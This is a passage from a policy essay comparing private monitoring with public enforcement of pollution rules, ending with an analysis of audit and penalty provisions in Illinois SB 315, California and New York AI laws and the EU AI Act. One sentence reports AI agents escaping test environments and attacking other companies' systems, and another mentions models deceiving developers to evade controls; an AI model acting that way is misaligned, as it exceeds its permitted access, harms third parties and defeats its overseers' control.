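A fund could have refused to pay for leaks from tanks that broke EPA's technical rules, but administrators were reluctant to. William Foskett, an EPA official, described their view to Yin and colleagues: "Assured financing for cleanups is a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice." A private insurer can more easily turn away a bad risk.

By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois could not pay their claims. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from 1 July 1995 tank owners there needed private insurance. Yin and colleagues compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

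| State | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks became rarer in all three states, as expected when federal rules were forcing owners to replace or upgrade old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's did. Across Michigan's roughly 26,000 facilities, that amounts to about 3,200 avoided leaks over eight years. At an average clean-up cost of $125,000, avoiding them saved about $400 million.

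This estimate assumes that Michigan's leak rate would otherwise have fallen by the same absolute amount as Illinois's. Michigan started with more leaks and slightly older tanks, so it may be fairer to assume the same percentage fall. Its rate would then have dropped to about 3.5 per 100 facilities without the change, and private insurance would have prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

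The comparison avoids a problem in the research on loans, where banks chose which borrowers got covenants. Almost every owner used a state fund where one existed, because taxpayers bore most of the cost. In Michigan, careful and careless owners all had to leave the fund at the same time. But the comparison includes only one state that made the change, so another event in Michigan in the mid-1990s could explain part of the result. Yin and colleagues call for studies of the nine other states that later closed their funds.

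About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from facilities that stayed open throughout. Those in Michigan had as many tanks over twenty years old after 1995 as before, while in Illinois the number rose by 31 per cent. Premiums help to explain the difference, because a station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 by replacing them a year early, which Yin and colleagues estimate cost the owner about $2,700. The other half came from facilities that closed. The ones that closed in Michigan had been more likely to leak, though Michigan did not lose a larger share of its facilities than Illinois did.

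Private insurance might also have led owners to hide leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues doubt this, partly because Michigan inspected 30 to 40 per cent of tanks each year and required another inspection whenever an owner removed one. Failing to report a suspected leak could cost an owner $11,000 a day. Buyers also usually tested the soil before buying a station. If these checks kept owners honest, the insurers owed some of their information about past leaks to public enforcement.

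The results support Ben-Shahar and Logue insofar as private insurers did better than a public one. They do not rule out the objection that insurers only undo the moral hazard they create, because owners had insurance both before and after 1995.

### Oil and gas wells in Texas

When an oil producer goes bankrupt, it may leave unplugged wells that can pollute groundwater. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas law that made it harder for producers to avoid paying for this damage. Texas had required some producers to provide financial security since 1991, and in June 2001 it extended the requirement to all of them.

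Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual operating licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The month depended on when the firm had first applied for a licence, possibly many years earlier. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already had to comply with similar firms that still had a few months left.

Firms with few assets usually buy a surety bond, in which a financial company (the surety) promises to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the firm closes and leaves environmental costs behind. The surety considers the firm's finances and safety record when it sets the premium, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Boomhower treats the bonds as a form of insurance, but a surety that has to pay can demand the money back from the producer. Most sureties also ask for collateral worth at least half of the bond, according to the insurance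 broker AssuredPartners in *What New Mexico's Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators*. A bond should therefore cause less moral hazard than an ordinary insurance policy, because a producer must still pay for its own wells if it can.

Many small firms left the industry when the rule took effect. The table, based on estimates in Boomhower's online appendix, shows the percentage of firms that left each year, counting from March.

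| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

Some of these firms might have closed a year or two later anyway, which could partly explain why so few left in 2003. An earlier version of the study, in Boomhower (2015), *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, reports that firms that left were more likely to have poor environmental records. Among the smallest 80 per cent of firms, those that stayed produced about 5 per cent less once they had to comply. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

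Pollution risks also fell. Firms that left the industry abandoned a total of about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month after it. Violations of water protection rules fell by a little under a quarter, and small producers accounted for the drop. Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas out of control, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51 per cent when compared with the trend in Louisiana.

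The evidence on pollution is somewhat weaker than the evidence on which firms left, because Boomhower mainly compares the years before and after the law instead of firms with different renewal dates. The figures for violations and blowouts also count from June 2001, when the law passed, about nine months before the first firms had to comply. Firms may have prepared early, but other events in those months could have contributed to the change. Boomhower checked every other rule for producers that Texas introduced or changed in 2001 and 2002, and found mostly procedural ones that seem unlikely to have prevented blowouts.

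It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from monitoring. Boomhower explains in an earlier version that if insurers cannot see how careful a firm is, a compulsory premium works like a tax, driving some firms out without making the others more careful. Texas law also accepts a cash deposit in place of a bond (Public.Law, *Tex. Nat. Resources Code Section 91.104*), and a producer that wants its deposit back has a reason to plug its wells even if no private party is watching. Firms with poor records left, which suggests that sureties charged them more or turned them away. But these firms were also mostly small, and any fixed cost burdens a small firm more heavily.

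A refusal also doesn't always mean that a firm is dangerous. In *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026), the chief executive of M&K Oil, a small Wyoming producer, told Cowboy State Daily that the company had tried several times to buy a $25,000 bond but nobody would provide one. It had to put up the whole amount in cash. Wyoming has now created a bonding pool, partly because producers were struggling to get bonds. If the pool charges safe and dangerous producers the same, it may repeat the mistake of Michigan's fund.

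### What the state supplied

Both cases depended on a good deal of law.

| | Fuel tanks in Michigan | Oil and gas wells in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Owners had to clean up leaks and could face lawsuits from people they harmed | Producers had to plug their wells |
| Duty to hold cover | At least $1 million per leak | A bond, a letter of credit or a cash deposit |
| Check on cover | State and federal officials believed that almost every owner complied | Firms had to provide security when they renewed their licences |
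| Penalty | Up to $11,000 a day for failing to report a leak | No permit to operate without security |

Texas regulators could use their main sanction without finding pollution. As the oil and gas lawyer John McFarland explains, a producer cannot get an operating permit without financial security. Checking for a missing bond is much easier than checking how well a firm maintains its wells. This may help explain why compulsory insurance can succeed where other rules do not. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that small tank owners can escape fines through bankruptcy and that firms ignore rules requiring them to manage their risks. Firms might ignore a duty to buy insurance too, but an official can check whether they have complied by asking for a certificate, without digging up the tank.

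Firms may still avoid the duty. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that low-revenue US oil and gas wells are especially likely to be transferred to low-revenue firms, and that transferred wells are less likely to be plugged. The Texas rule seems to have had the opposite effect, moving production to larger firms.

Neither study tests the effectiveness claim directly, because neither compares the same insurance under weak and strong penalties for pollution. The Michigan study does show that a legal duty to have cover was not enough by itself, even with a public fund. The duty applied both before and after 1995, but the additional fall in leaks came only when private insurers began to charge for risk.

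The Texas study comes closer to testing the quantity claim. The state required more firms to have security, which gave sureties a reason to examine producers they might otherwise never have dealt with. This is a simpler form of complementarity than the one in which strict regulators make each insurer's inspection more effective. The study also lends some support to the necessity claim for firms that could not pay for the harm they cause, since they have little reason to buy cover voluntarily. Wealthier firms may well buy insurance without a legal duty, but the moral hazard objection is strongest for them.

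The amount of cover also matters, because an insurer has little reason to prevent damage beyond the policy's limit. The $1 million of cover that EPA required was eight times the average cost of cleaning up a fuel leak. By contrast, bonds for oil and gas wells are often very small relative to the damage a producer could do, according to Boomhower's earlier version. A state that requires only a small bond may force out the weakest firms but still give the surety little reason to watch the others.

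## Can private monitoring work where public enforcement is weak?

Private monitoring can reduce pollution where public enforcement is weak if the monitor has its own reasons to care about pollution and its own way to punish the firm. The best evidence comes from contracts in which US companies require their suppliers to protect the environment. These requirements seem to have reduced pollution more in states with fewer inspections and enforcement actions, the opposite of what Choy and colleagues found for bank loans. But federal law applies even in the most lenient of these states. When the chemical industry tried to police itself without any penalties, the results were poor.

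### Lenders and state climate targets

Demerjian, Park and Yang (2025), in *When Climate Regulations Step In, Do Lenders Step Back?*, studied loan contracts in US states that adopted targets for greenhouse gas emissions. Lenders relied less on environmental covenants once a state had a target, according to Cen, Dai and colleagues (2025) in *Monitoring the Green Line*. In the loans studied, private monitoring and public policy were substitutes.

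They used state climate targets to measure public policy, whereas Choy and colleagues counted past inspections and enforcement actions. Adopting a target gives banks a reason to expect stricter rules, but it doesn't mean the state has inspected or fined anyone yet.

A climate target is also a strange test of whether lenders respond to enforcement, because carbon dioxide does not contaminate the land that secures a loan. A typical covenant lets the bank demand a clean-up if it suspects hazardous materials on the borrower's property. A state could pursue its carbon target for years without making an expensive clean-up order more likely. So it is not obvious why the target would lead banks to drop such covenants, and something else about the states that adopted targets may explain part of the result.

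Fewer covenants do not necessarily mean less pressure from lenders either. *Banking on Carbon* (Ivanov, Kruttli and Watugala, 2024) examines cap-and-trade, which requires companies to hold a permit for every tonne they emit. High-emission companies that came under such a policy got shorter loans and higher interest rates. A shorter loan lets the bank reconsider sooner, so it can partly substitute for a covenant. The changes mainly affected private companies, and lenders outside the regulated banking system took a larger part in the loans. If banks responded to climate targets in the same way, Demerjian and colleagues may have found a change in how lenders control borrowers rather than weaker control.

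### Customers and their suppliers

A company that buys parts from a polluting factory has reason to worry about the pollution, because EPA might shut the factory down and interrupt the supply, or the company's own shareholders and customers might object. Johnston doubted that customers could see what happens inside a factory, but a large customer can include a right to inspect the factory in its contract.

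Cen and colleagues collected 6,031 supply contracts that US companies disclosed to the Securities and Exchange Commission between 1996 and 2022, and used a large language model to help extract their terms. About 21 per cent contained an environmental covenant. The share was 31 per cent when the supplier was in a highly polluting industry, such as chemicals or steel.

Two of the contracts show how such covenants work. A 2022 agreement lets the drug company Sarepta send an auditor, at its own expense, into the plant of its manufacturer, Catalent, once a year to check that it complies with environmental law. The auditor can do an inspector's job but still uses the law as the standard. A 2021 agreement requires a supplier of Outset Medical to tell Outset immediately about any visit from an environmental regulator, which is useful only if regulators visit.

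Cen and colleagues classed a state as strict in a given year if it had more inspections and enforcement actions per industrial site than the median state. They calculated the share of each supplier's plants that were in strict states. For suppliers in highly polluting industries, the probability of having a covenant was about 13 percentage points lower if all their plants were in strict states than if none were. For other suppliers, enforcement made no detectable difference. Highly polluting suppliers were on average about 9 points more likely than others to have a covenant, and strict enforcement seems to remove most of that gap.

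Cen and colleagues compared suppliers' toxic emissions in the three years before and after a new contract. Emissions fell by about 5 per cent more at suppliers whose new contracts included an environmental covenant than at those whose new contracts did not.

| Suppliers' exposure to enforcement | Change in emissions after a covenant (logarithmic scale) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
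| Below the median | −0.065 | Yes |
| Above the median | −0.023 | No |

The difference between the two groups was not quite significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.054). Suppliers with covenants also hired more environmental specialists, and the estimated increase was again larger where enforcement was weaker, though it was not significant in either group alone.

Suppliers that already planned to clean up may have been more willing to accept a covenant. Cen and colleagues therefore looked at companies that a supplier took over. A supplier presumably does not buy a competitor because of the environmental terms in its own customer contracts, but those terms can affect the acquired plants once the deal closes. Emissions fell more at companies whose buyer had such covenants than at those whose buyer had none. Nothing similar happened when an announced takeover was cancelled. This makes it more likely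 that the covenants themselves had an effect. However, the estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level and rests on 584 yearly observations of plants. A buyer with environmentally demanding customers may also have had stricter policies of its own.

### The same elections, the opposite answer

Choy and colleagues used close congressional elections to argue that enforcement and private monitoring are complements. Cen and colleagues used the same method but concluded that they are substitutes, because enforcement again weakened the link between a supplier's pollution and the use of covenants.

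These estimates are too large to take literally. They imply that moving all of a polluting supplier's plants into strict states would lower the probability of a covenant by 194 or 289 percentage points more than for other suppliers, depending on how Democratic wins are counted. A probability cannot fall by more than 100 points. The test uses only 1,739 contracts, and few of them are likely to involve highly polluting suppliers, who account for 7.5 per cent of the full sample. At most, these results support the direction of the effect. The ordinary comparison between suppliers gives a more believable estimate of its size but is less able to rule out other explanations.

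### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The two studies reached opposite findings on how strict enforcement affects both how often companies write covenants and how much the covenants achieve. Choy and colleagues found more covenants and larger cuts in pollution where enforcement was strict, while Cen and colleagues found fewer covenants among polluters and smaller cuts. The conflict therefore can't be resolved by supposing that strict enforcement makes covenants more common but less effective.

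The range of enforcement also does not explain much by itself, because both studies compare US states over mostly the same years, with similar counts of inspections and enforcement actions.

A more promising explanation is that lenders and customers fear different things. A bank mainly fears liabilities that the state creates. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* found that borrowers polluted more after a change in the law made their lenders less liable for clean-ups. A customer may fear the pollution itself, or at least the publicity, and a strict regulator reduces that danger before the customer has to act.

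The contracts offer some support for this. Customers that wrote more about the environment in their annual reports were more likely to include covenants. Customers with more shareholders committed to responsible investment also seemed more likely to include them, but that finding is less certain. However, Cen and colleagues also expected customers to worry about EPA penalties that could disrupt their supplies, and that worry would make a customer behave more like a bank.

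An invented example shows how these motives could produce opposite results in the same states. Firms' compliance costs are spread evenly from 0 to 200, and each firm complies if it expects to lose at least its own cost by polluting. Whatever the regulator does, a customer has a 40 per cent chance of discovering a violation and cancelling a contract worth 300 to the firm, which adds 120 to the expected loss. A bank reacts only to the danger of a fine, and its threat to withdraw credit adds an amount equal to the expected fine.

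| Expected fine | Firms that comply without a private monitor | Extra firms that comply because of a customer (percentage points) | Extra firms that comply because of a bank (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 0 |
| 50 | 25% | 60 | 25 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 150 | 75% | 25 | 25 |
| 200 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

If the expected fine is 50 in lenient states and 100 in strict ones, the bank's monitoring achieves more in strict states and the customer's achieves less. Choy and colleagues would then be right about lenders, and Cen and colleagues about customers. Above 100, both kinds of monitoring achieve less as fines rise, as in the first example of complements turning into substitutes. With no fines, the customer's monitoring still achieves a great deal, but the bank's achieves nothing.

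This cannot be the whole explanation, because Demerjian and colleagues also studied lenders. The difference between expected and past enforcement may matter. Lui (2021), in *Essays on Accounting and Environmental Covenants in US Private Lending Agreements*, found that when borrowers without an environmental covenant broke a federal environmental law, their later loan contracts required them to comply with more environmental laws. A bank may learn something about a particular borrower from a past violation that it cannot learn from a state target.

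However, Lui also found that borrowers who breached an existing covenant got *less* demanding environmental terms in their next contracts. These borrowers increased their capital spending within one to two years, while borrowers who broke the law without having a covenant did not. Perhaps they had fixed the problem and their banks saw less need for strict terms. Capital spending can pay for many things besides pollution control, but the contrast gives some reason to think that a covenant has an effect beyond that of discovering the violation.

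Lenders' private discipline can weaken when they expect regulation to loosen. The economists Erten and Ongena studied President Trump's unexpected withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement, which gave banks a reason to expect weaker rules. In Republican states, and in states that did not sue the government over the withdrawal, banks then paid less attention to environmental risk when they set interest rates. In this case, private discipline and public rules look like complements rather than substitutes.

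Dai, Macciocchi and Morris, in *Environmental Covenants and Lenders’ Economic Incentives*, suggest a different way to think about lenders, based on when polluters pay:

- If polluters never pay, the bank may not care about pollution.
- If they pay in full and promptly, the bank cares, but the ordinary terms of a loan are enough to protect it.
- If they pay in full but years later, the bank needs terms that deal with pollution specifically, because a borrower can look healthy while its liabilities grow.

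They believe US enforcement has often been effective but slow. Their examples of hidden costs include $1.79 billion in 2009 in the bankruptcy of the mining company ASARCO, and $5.15 billion in 2014 in the bankruptcy of the chemical company Tronox. They say these liabilities also rank ahead of the bank's loan, so a borrower can save money now at the bank's expense.

If they are right, more enforcement gives a bank a reason to write covenants when it makes a polluter more likely to pay eventually, but reduces the need for them when it makes the polluter pay sooner. Climate targets might have the second effect if they warn banks early about costs that a higher interest rate can cover. The higher rates and shorter loans that Ivanov and colleagues found would fit this account, but nobody seems to have tested the link directly. This account also doesn't fully explain Erten and Ongena's results,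 unless banks thought that the withdrawal made polluters less likely ever to pay.

The definition of a covenant may matter as much as any of this. Cen and colleagues counted the three types of covenant in Choy and colleagues' study, but also promises to comply with environmental law. About 18 per cent of their contracts contained such a promise, so fewer than 3 per cent had only the other types. Only 1.6 per cent required an audit. A customer that trusts the regulator to enforce the law might leave out a promise to obey it but still insist on an audit. Strict enforcement would then reduce the number of covenants without reducing checking. Repeating the analysis with only the types that Choy and colleagues counted would be a simple way to test whether the definition matters.

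There is also some evidence that private monitors do not replace one another. Suppliers whose bank loans had environmental covenants were about 3 percentage points more likely to also have them in their supply contracts. One monitor's work may help the other, although some companies may just be more likely to face covenants of every kind.

At present, the different motives of lenders and customers seem the best explanation for the conflict between Choy and colleagues and Cen and colleagues, though the definition of covenants is almost as plausible. More of the evidence on lenders suggests that their monitoring complements public enforcement, since *Lenders’ Environmental Monitoring* agrees with Choy and colleagues. But given the result from the climate targets, the relationship may depend on the kind of policy as well as the kind of monitor.

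### Can an industry police itself?

Customers can cancel orders and banks can refuse loans, but the US chemical industry tried a form of private monitoring that initially carried no such threat. In the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster had damaged the whole industry's reputation, the Chemical Manufacturers Association introduced Responsible Care. Members had to commit to the programme's codes on matters such as preventing pollution and making chemical processes safer. But they reported on their own progress, and the programme had no explicit sanctions for members that broke their commitments.

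Economic theory supports two opposite predictions about such a programme. Companies share the industry's reputation, so pressure from other members might lead them to improve. But each company benefits from that reputation whether or not it spends money protecting it, so membership may be especially attractive to companies that plan to do little.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. They adjusted for the toxicity of the chemicals, the size of each plant and its type of business. Members tended to be dirtier than similar companies to begin with, and they improved more slowly than non-members after the programme started.

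It would be hard to argue from these results that Responsible Care reduced pollution much at its members' plants, but they do not prove that it made members pollute more. Members chose to join the association, and they may have differed from other companies in ways the data do not capture. The companies also reported their own emissions, so members could have looked worse if the programme encouraged them to keep better records. Non-members may even have improved because the programme put pressure on the whole industry.

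King and Lenox conclude that industries will struggle to keep self-regulation effective without explicit sanctions. A trade association could impose these itself, rather than relying on the state, by fining members, publishing the names of those that fail to comply, or expelling them. Since members and non-members were subject to the same environmental laws, the comparison is better evidence about the lack of penalties within the programme than about weak public enforcement. Public enforcement was evidently not enough to make the members' promises effective.

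The association later changed its name to the American Chemistry Council and, in the mid-2000s, began to require members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. A company could no longer satisfy the programme just by reporting on itself, and if it lost its certificate, it would no longer meet a condition of membership. King and Lenox studied the earlier period, so their findings do not apply to the programme after it began to require certification.

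Certification also has two weaknesses. An auditor who checks a management system asks whether the company has procedures for finding and correcting problems, which is different from measuring its emissions. And a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, as the plants in Gujarat did. An association could assign the auditors itself and repeat some of their work, but it would have to be willing to embarrass or expel the companies that pay its membership fees.

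### When companies keep promises to audit themselves

Since 1995, EPA has reduced penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them and correct them. Short and Toffel, who also studied audits of suppliers' factories, examined which companies kept their promises to police themselves under a regulator's oversight. Their paper, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act.

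Companies were more likely to keep their commitments when the regulator's inspectors paid close attention to them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made those commitments under an explicit threat of sanctions.

Short and Toffel's explanation is that threats can weaken a company's sense that it ought to comply. If EPA invites plants to audit themselves and warns of penalties if they don't, some managers may do just enough to satisfy the agency instead of using the audit to find problems. A simpler explanation is that threats change which companies agree to audit themselves. Without a threat, the volunteers will mostly be companies that already want to improve, while a threat also brings in reluctant ones. A regulator should use threats sparingly if they weaken motivation, but if they only bring in reluctant companies, those companies might have done even less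 without them.

The surveillance finding is another exception to the tendency of private monitoring to substitute for public inspection. Inspections seem to have given companies a reason to take their own monitoring seriously, so the two were complements. The risk of an inspection can keep a monitor honest even when the inspector would have found nothing new.

Companies with a poor record of compliance, where self-policing had the most to achieve, were significantly less likely to keep their promises to police themselves. Short and Toffel conclude that self-policing cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence. It may still help a regulator with few inspectors if companies with good records can largely police themselves and the inspectors concentrate on the others. That works only if the regulator can tell the two groups apart and the good companies still expect an occasional inspection.

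### How one study could separate the two

A study that compared four groups of firms could measure complementarity directly. Let *R*(*m*, *e*) be the reduction in pollution, where *m* is 1 if there is a private monitor and 0 if not, and *e* is 1 if public penalties are strict and 0 if they are weak. The quantity of interest is

[*R*(1, 1) − *R*(0, 1)] − [*R*(1, 0) − *R*(0, 0)]

The first bracket is the monitor's effect under strict penalties, and the second is its effect under weak ones. Monitoring and penalties are complements if the difference is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

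To make the four groups comparable, the researchers would assign both monitors and penalties at random. A state planning new fines could phase them in over several years and choose by lottery which plants faced them first. The researchers could also pay auditors to visit a random selection of plants in each group. They would need to measure pollution themselves, since plants and auditors may both have reasons to report low figures.

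Several details would decide whether the results could settle the argument:

- **The number of visits.** In one part of the experiment, every private monitor should make the same number of visits, which would test the effectiveness claim. In another, banks or customers should decide for themselves how often to check, which would test the quantity claim.
- **The level of the penalties.** There should be at least three levels, including none. In the example with banks and customers, a comparison of fines of 50 and 150 would show no change in the bank's contribution, although it was twice as large at 100. The group without penalties would test the necessity claim.
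- **Inspections and sanctions.** The researchers should vary them separately, because Short and Toffel found that surveillance and threats can work in opposite directions.
- **The kind of monitor.** Banks and customers should face the same penalties and use the same covenants. If they still responded differently, their motives would be the likely reason.

Such a study would have to be large. With equal groups, the standard error of the difference in the monitor's effect between the two penalty brackets is twice that of its average effect, so measuring the difference equally precisely takes four times as many plants, or 2,000 if 500 were enough to show whether monitoring worked on average. Adding a third level of fines or a second kind of monitor would require more.

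The group without penalties would be the hardest to create. A bank that makes a ten-year loan will still worry about fines if a state suspends them for only two years. The suspension would have to last at least as long as the loan, or the study would have to use loans and supply contracts that end before the fines return.

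## Which laws provide for audits of frontier AI developers, and who can penalise what auditors find?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The state can seek a penalty if a developer skips the audit or breaks its own safety rules. California, New York and the European Union regulate many of the same companies but do not require yearly audits. None of these laws punishes a developer merely because an auditor's report is unfavourable.

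The laws apply to companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models. The state laws that regulate these developers directly set the threshold for these models at 10^26 computing operations and mainly address catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A model might contribute to such an incident by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

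| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an outside audit? | Yes, every year | No | No | Not under the Act, but the code generally calls for outside tests |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, or the European Commission if it appoints its own experts |
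| What may the auditor see? | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Enough to test the model; the Commission can demand source code |
| Who receives the report? | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends one to the state | The developer | The developer | The developer and the EU's AI Office |
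| What is the largest penalty for the developer? | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | California: $1 million per violation. New York: $1 million, then $3 million | None under these two laws | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| From when? | Audits from 2028 | California: January 2026. New York: January 2027 | In stages up to 2029 | Fines since August 2026 |

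### The yearly audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. They apply to frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer that passes that threshold later has 90 days before it must hire an auditor.

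Each of these developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. But the law leaves the content largely to the developer, so an auditor in Illinois will mostly compare a company's conduct with the company's own promises, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could compare the particles from a chimney with a legal limit of 150 milligrams.

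The audit also covers the transparency report that a developer must publish with each new model, and the summaries of internal risks that it must send to the state, normally every three months. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different part of the law, and the audit does not directly cover it. The auditor would look at incidents mainly because the developer must explain in its framework how it identifies and responds to them.

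The auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The law gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

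The law does not give the auditor a separate right to test a model. Some auditors may negotiate one, but a developer could plausibly satisfy the law with an audit of documents and procedures alone. The chemical industry's certification scheme has a similar weakness, since an auditor can approve a company's management system without measuring its emissions.

The auditor gives its report to the developer, which must within 30 days publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. The officials can ask for access to the report, but the same redactions apply.

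Another provision keeps unredacted reports confidential if the officials obtain them, so the legislators seem to have expected that they sometimes would. The Attorney General might obtain one during a lawsuit, for instance. Until the officials have an unredacted report, they depend partly on the developer's judgement about what to remove. Auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, sent their reports to the regulator as well as to the plant.

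Employees may fill some of the gaps. SB 315 protects staff who work on critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a violation. These employees could therefore report a company they knew had misled its auditor, which might discourage companies from misleading auditors.

The final law has the same audit and penalty provisions as the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a Senate amendment from May. But legislators dropped a sentence that would have excused a model's original developer when an unrelated party modifies the model, which makes it less clear who is responsible for a modified version.

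### What happens after a bad report

Only the Attorney General can seek the main penalties in SB 315, and has to go to court to do so. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. A developer can incur one by:

- failing to have the audit;
- failing to comply with its own framework;
- failing to publish or send a required document;
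- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith;
- failing to report a critical safety incident.

An unfavourable audit can lead to a penalty only if the auditor has found one of the listed violations, because an unfavourable result is not itself on the list. This would apply, for example, to an audit of how a developer checks whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon.

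| What the auditor finds | Has the developer violated SB 315? |
|---|---|
| The framework promises a test before every release, but the developer skipped one | Yes, it did not comply with its framework |
| The framework relies on a different test, which the auditor thinks is weak | Probably not |
| The developer ran the promised test, found a danger, and released the model as its framework allowed | Probably not |

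SB 315 contains no general ban on releasing a dangerous model, so whether a release is legal depends largely on the framework. If the framework allows a release, the auditor may criticise the decision and recommend a stricter policy, but the developer can ignore the recommendation without breaking the law.

In the deterrence condition, the audit mainly raises *p*, the probability that the authorities discover a violation. It does not change the fine, *F*, and whether a few million dollars can deter companies of this size is a separate question.

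The developer can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that expects to break a strict rule could therefore weaken the rule first. Journalists and legislators would see the change, which may embarrass the company, but the auditor would presumably judge later conduct by the new version. A detailed framework also creates more risk of violations than a vague one, so the law may give companies a reason to promise less. The ten compulsory subjects limit this only partly, because they determine what a framework must discuss but not how strict it must be.

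### How independent would the auditor be?

SB 315 forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids the developer from making any payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. As in the models of collusion, an auditor who wants to keep a client may be lenient even without a bribe.

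In some respects, Illinois has weaker safeguards than Gujarat had before the experiment. SB 315 requires auditors to be competent, but unlike Gujarat's rules, it does not require state certification or limit how long an auditor can work for the same client. It also contains no penalty for an auditor who files a false report, and it lacks the parts of Gujarat's reform that seem to have made auditors more honest, such as random assignment and backchecks. The state gets no power of its own to inspect a laboratory or test a model, so officials would find it hard to repeat an auditor's work.

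Audits of frontier AI developers may work better than those in Gujarat. Developers will have to publish redacted audit reports, so other experts can criticise an audit that looks superficial. The audits will also cover a handful of famous companies instead of thousands of factories, and an auditor who approved a developer shortly before a disaster might never find another client. But the redactions could hide the details critics need, and a disaster may be so unlikely in any one year that auditors care more about keeping a rich client.

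### California and New York: safety frameworks without audits

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26*. Like the Illinois law, it requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and report critical safety incidents. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they do not have to use any. If a developer violates its framework and no outsider checks, the state may learn of it only through an employee or an accident.

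Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that SB 53 sets a high bar for which incidents developers must report. In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' computer systems. Such an attack may do serious damage without injuring anyone. Under SB 315, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. An auditor could therefore find an escape that the developer never had to report.

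New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is similar to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires an outside audit, so the yearly audit is the main requirement that Illinois adds.

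### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws that regulate AI auditors without obliging any developer to hire one. SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO is a private auditor that the agency recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. It may charge the developer market rates, but its fee must not depend on the result. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework.

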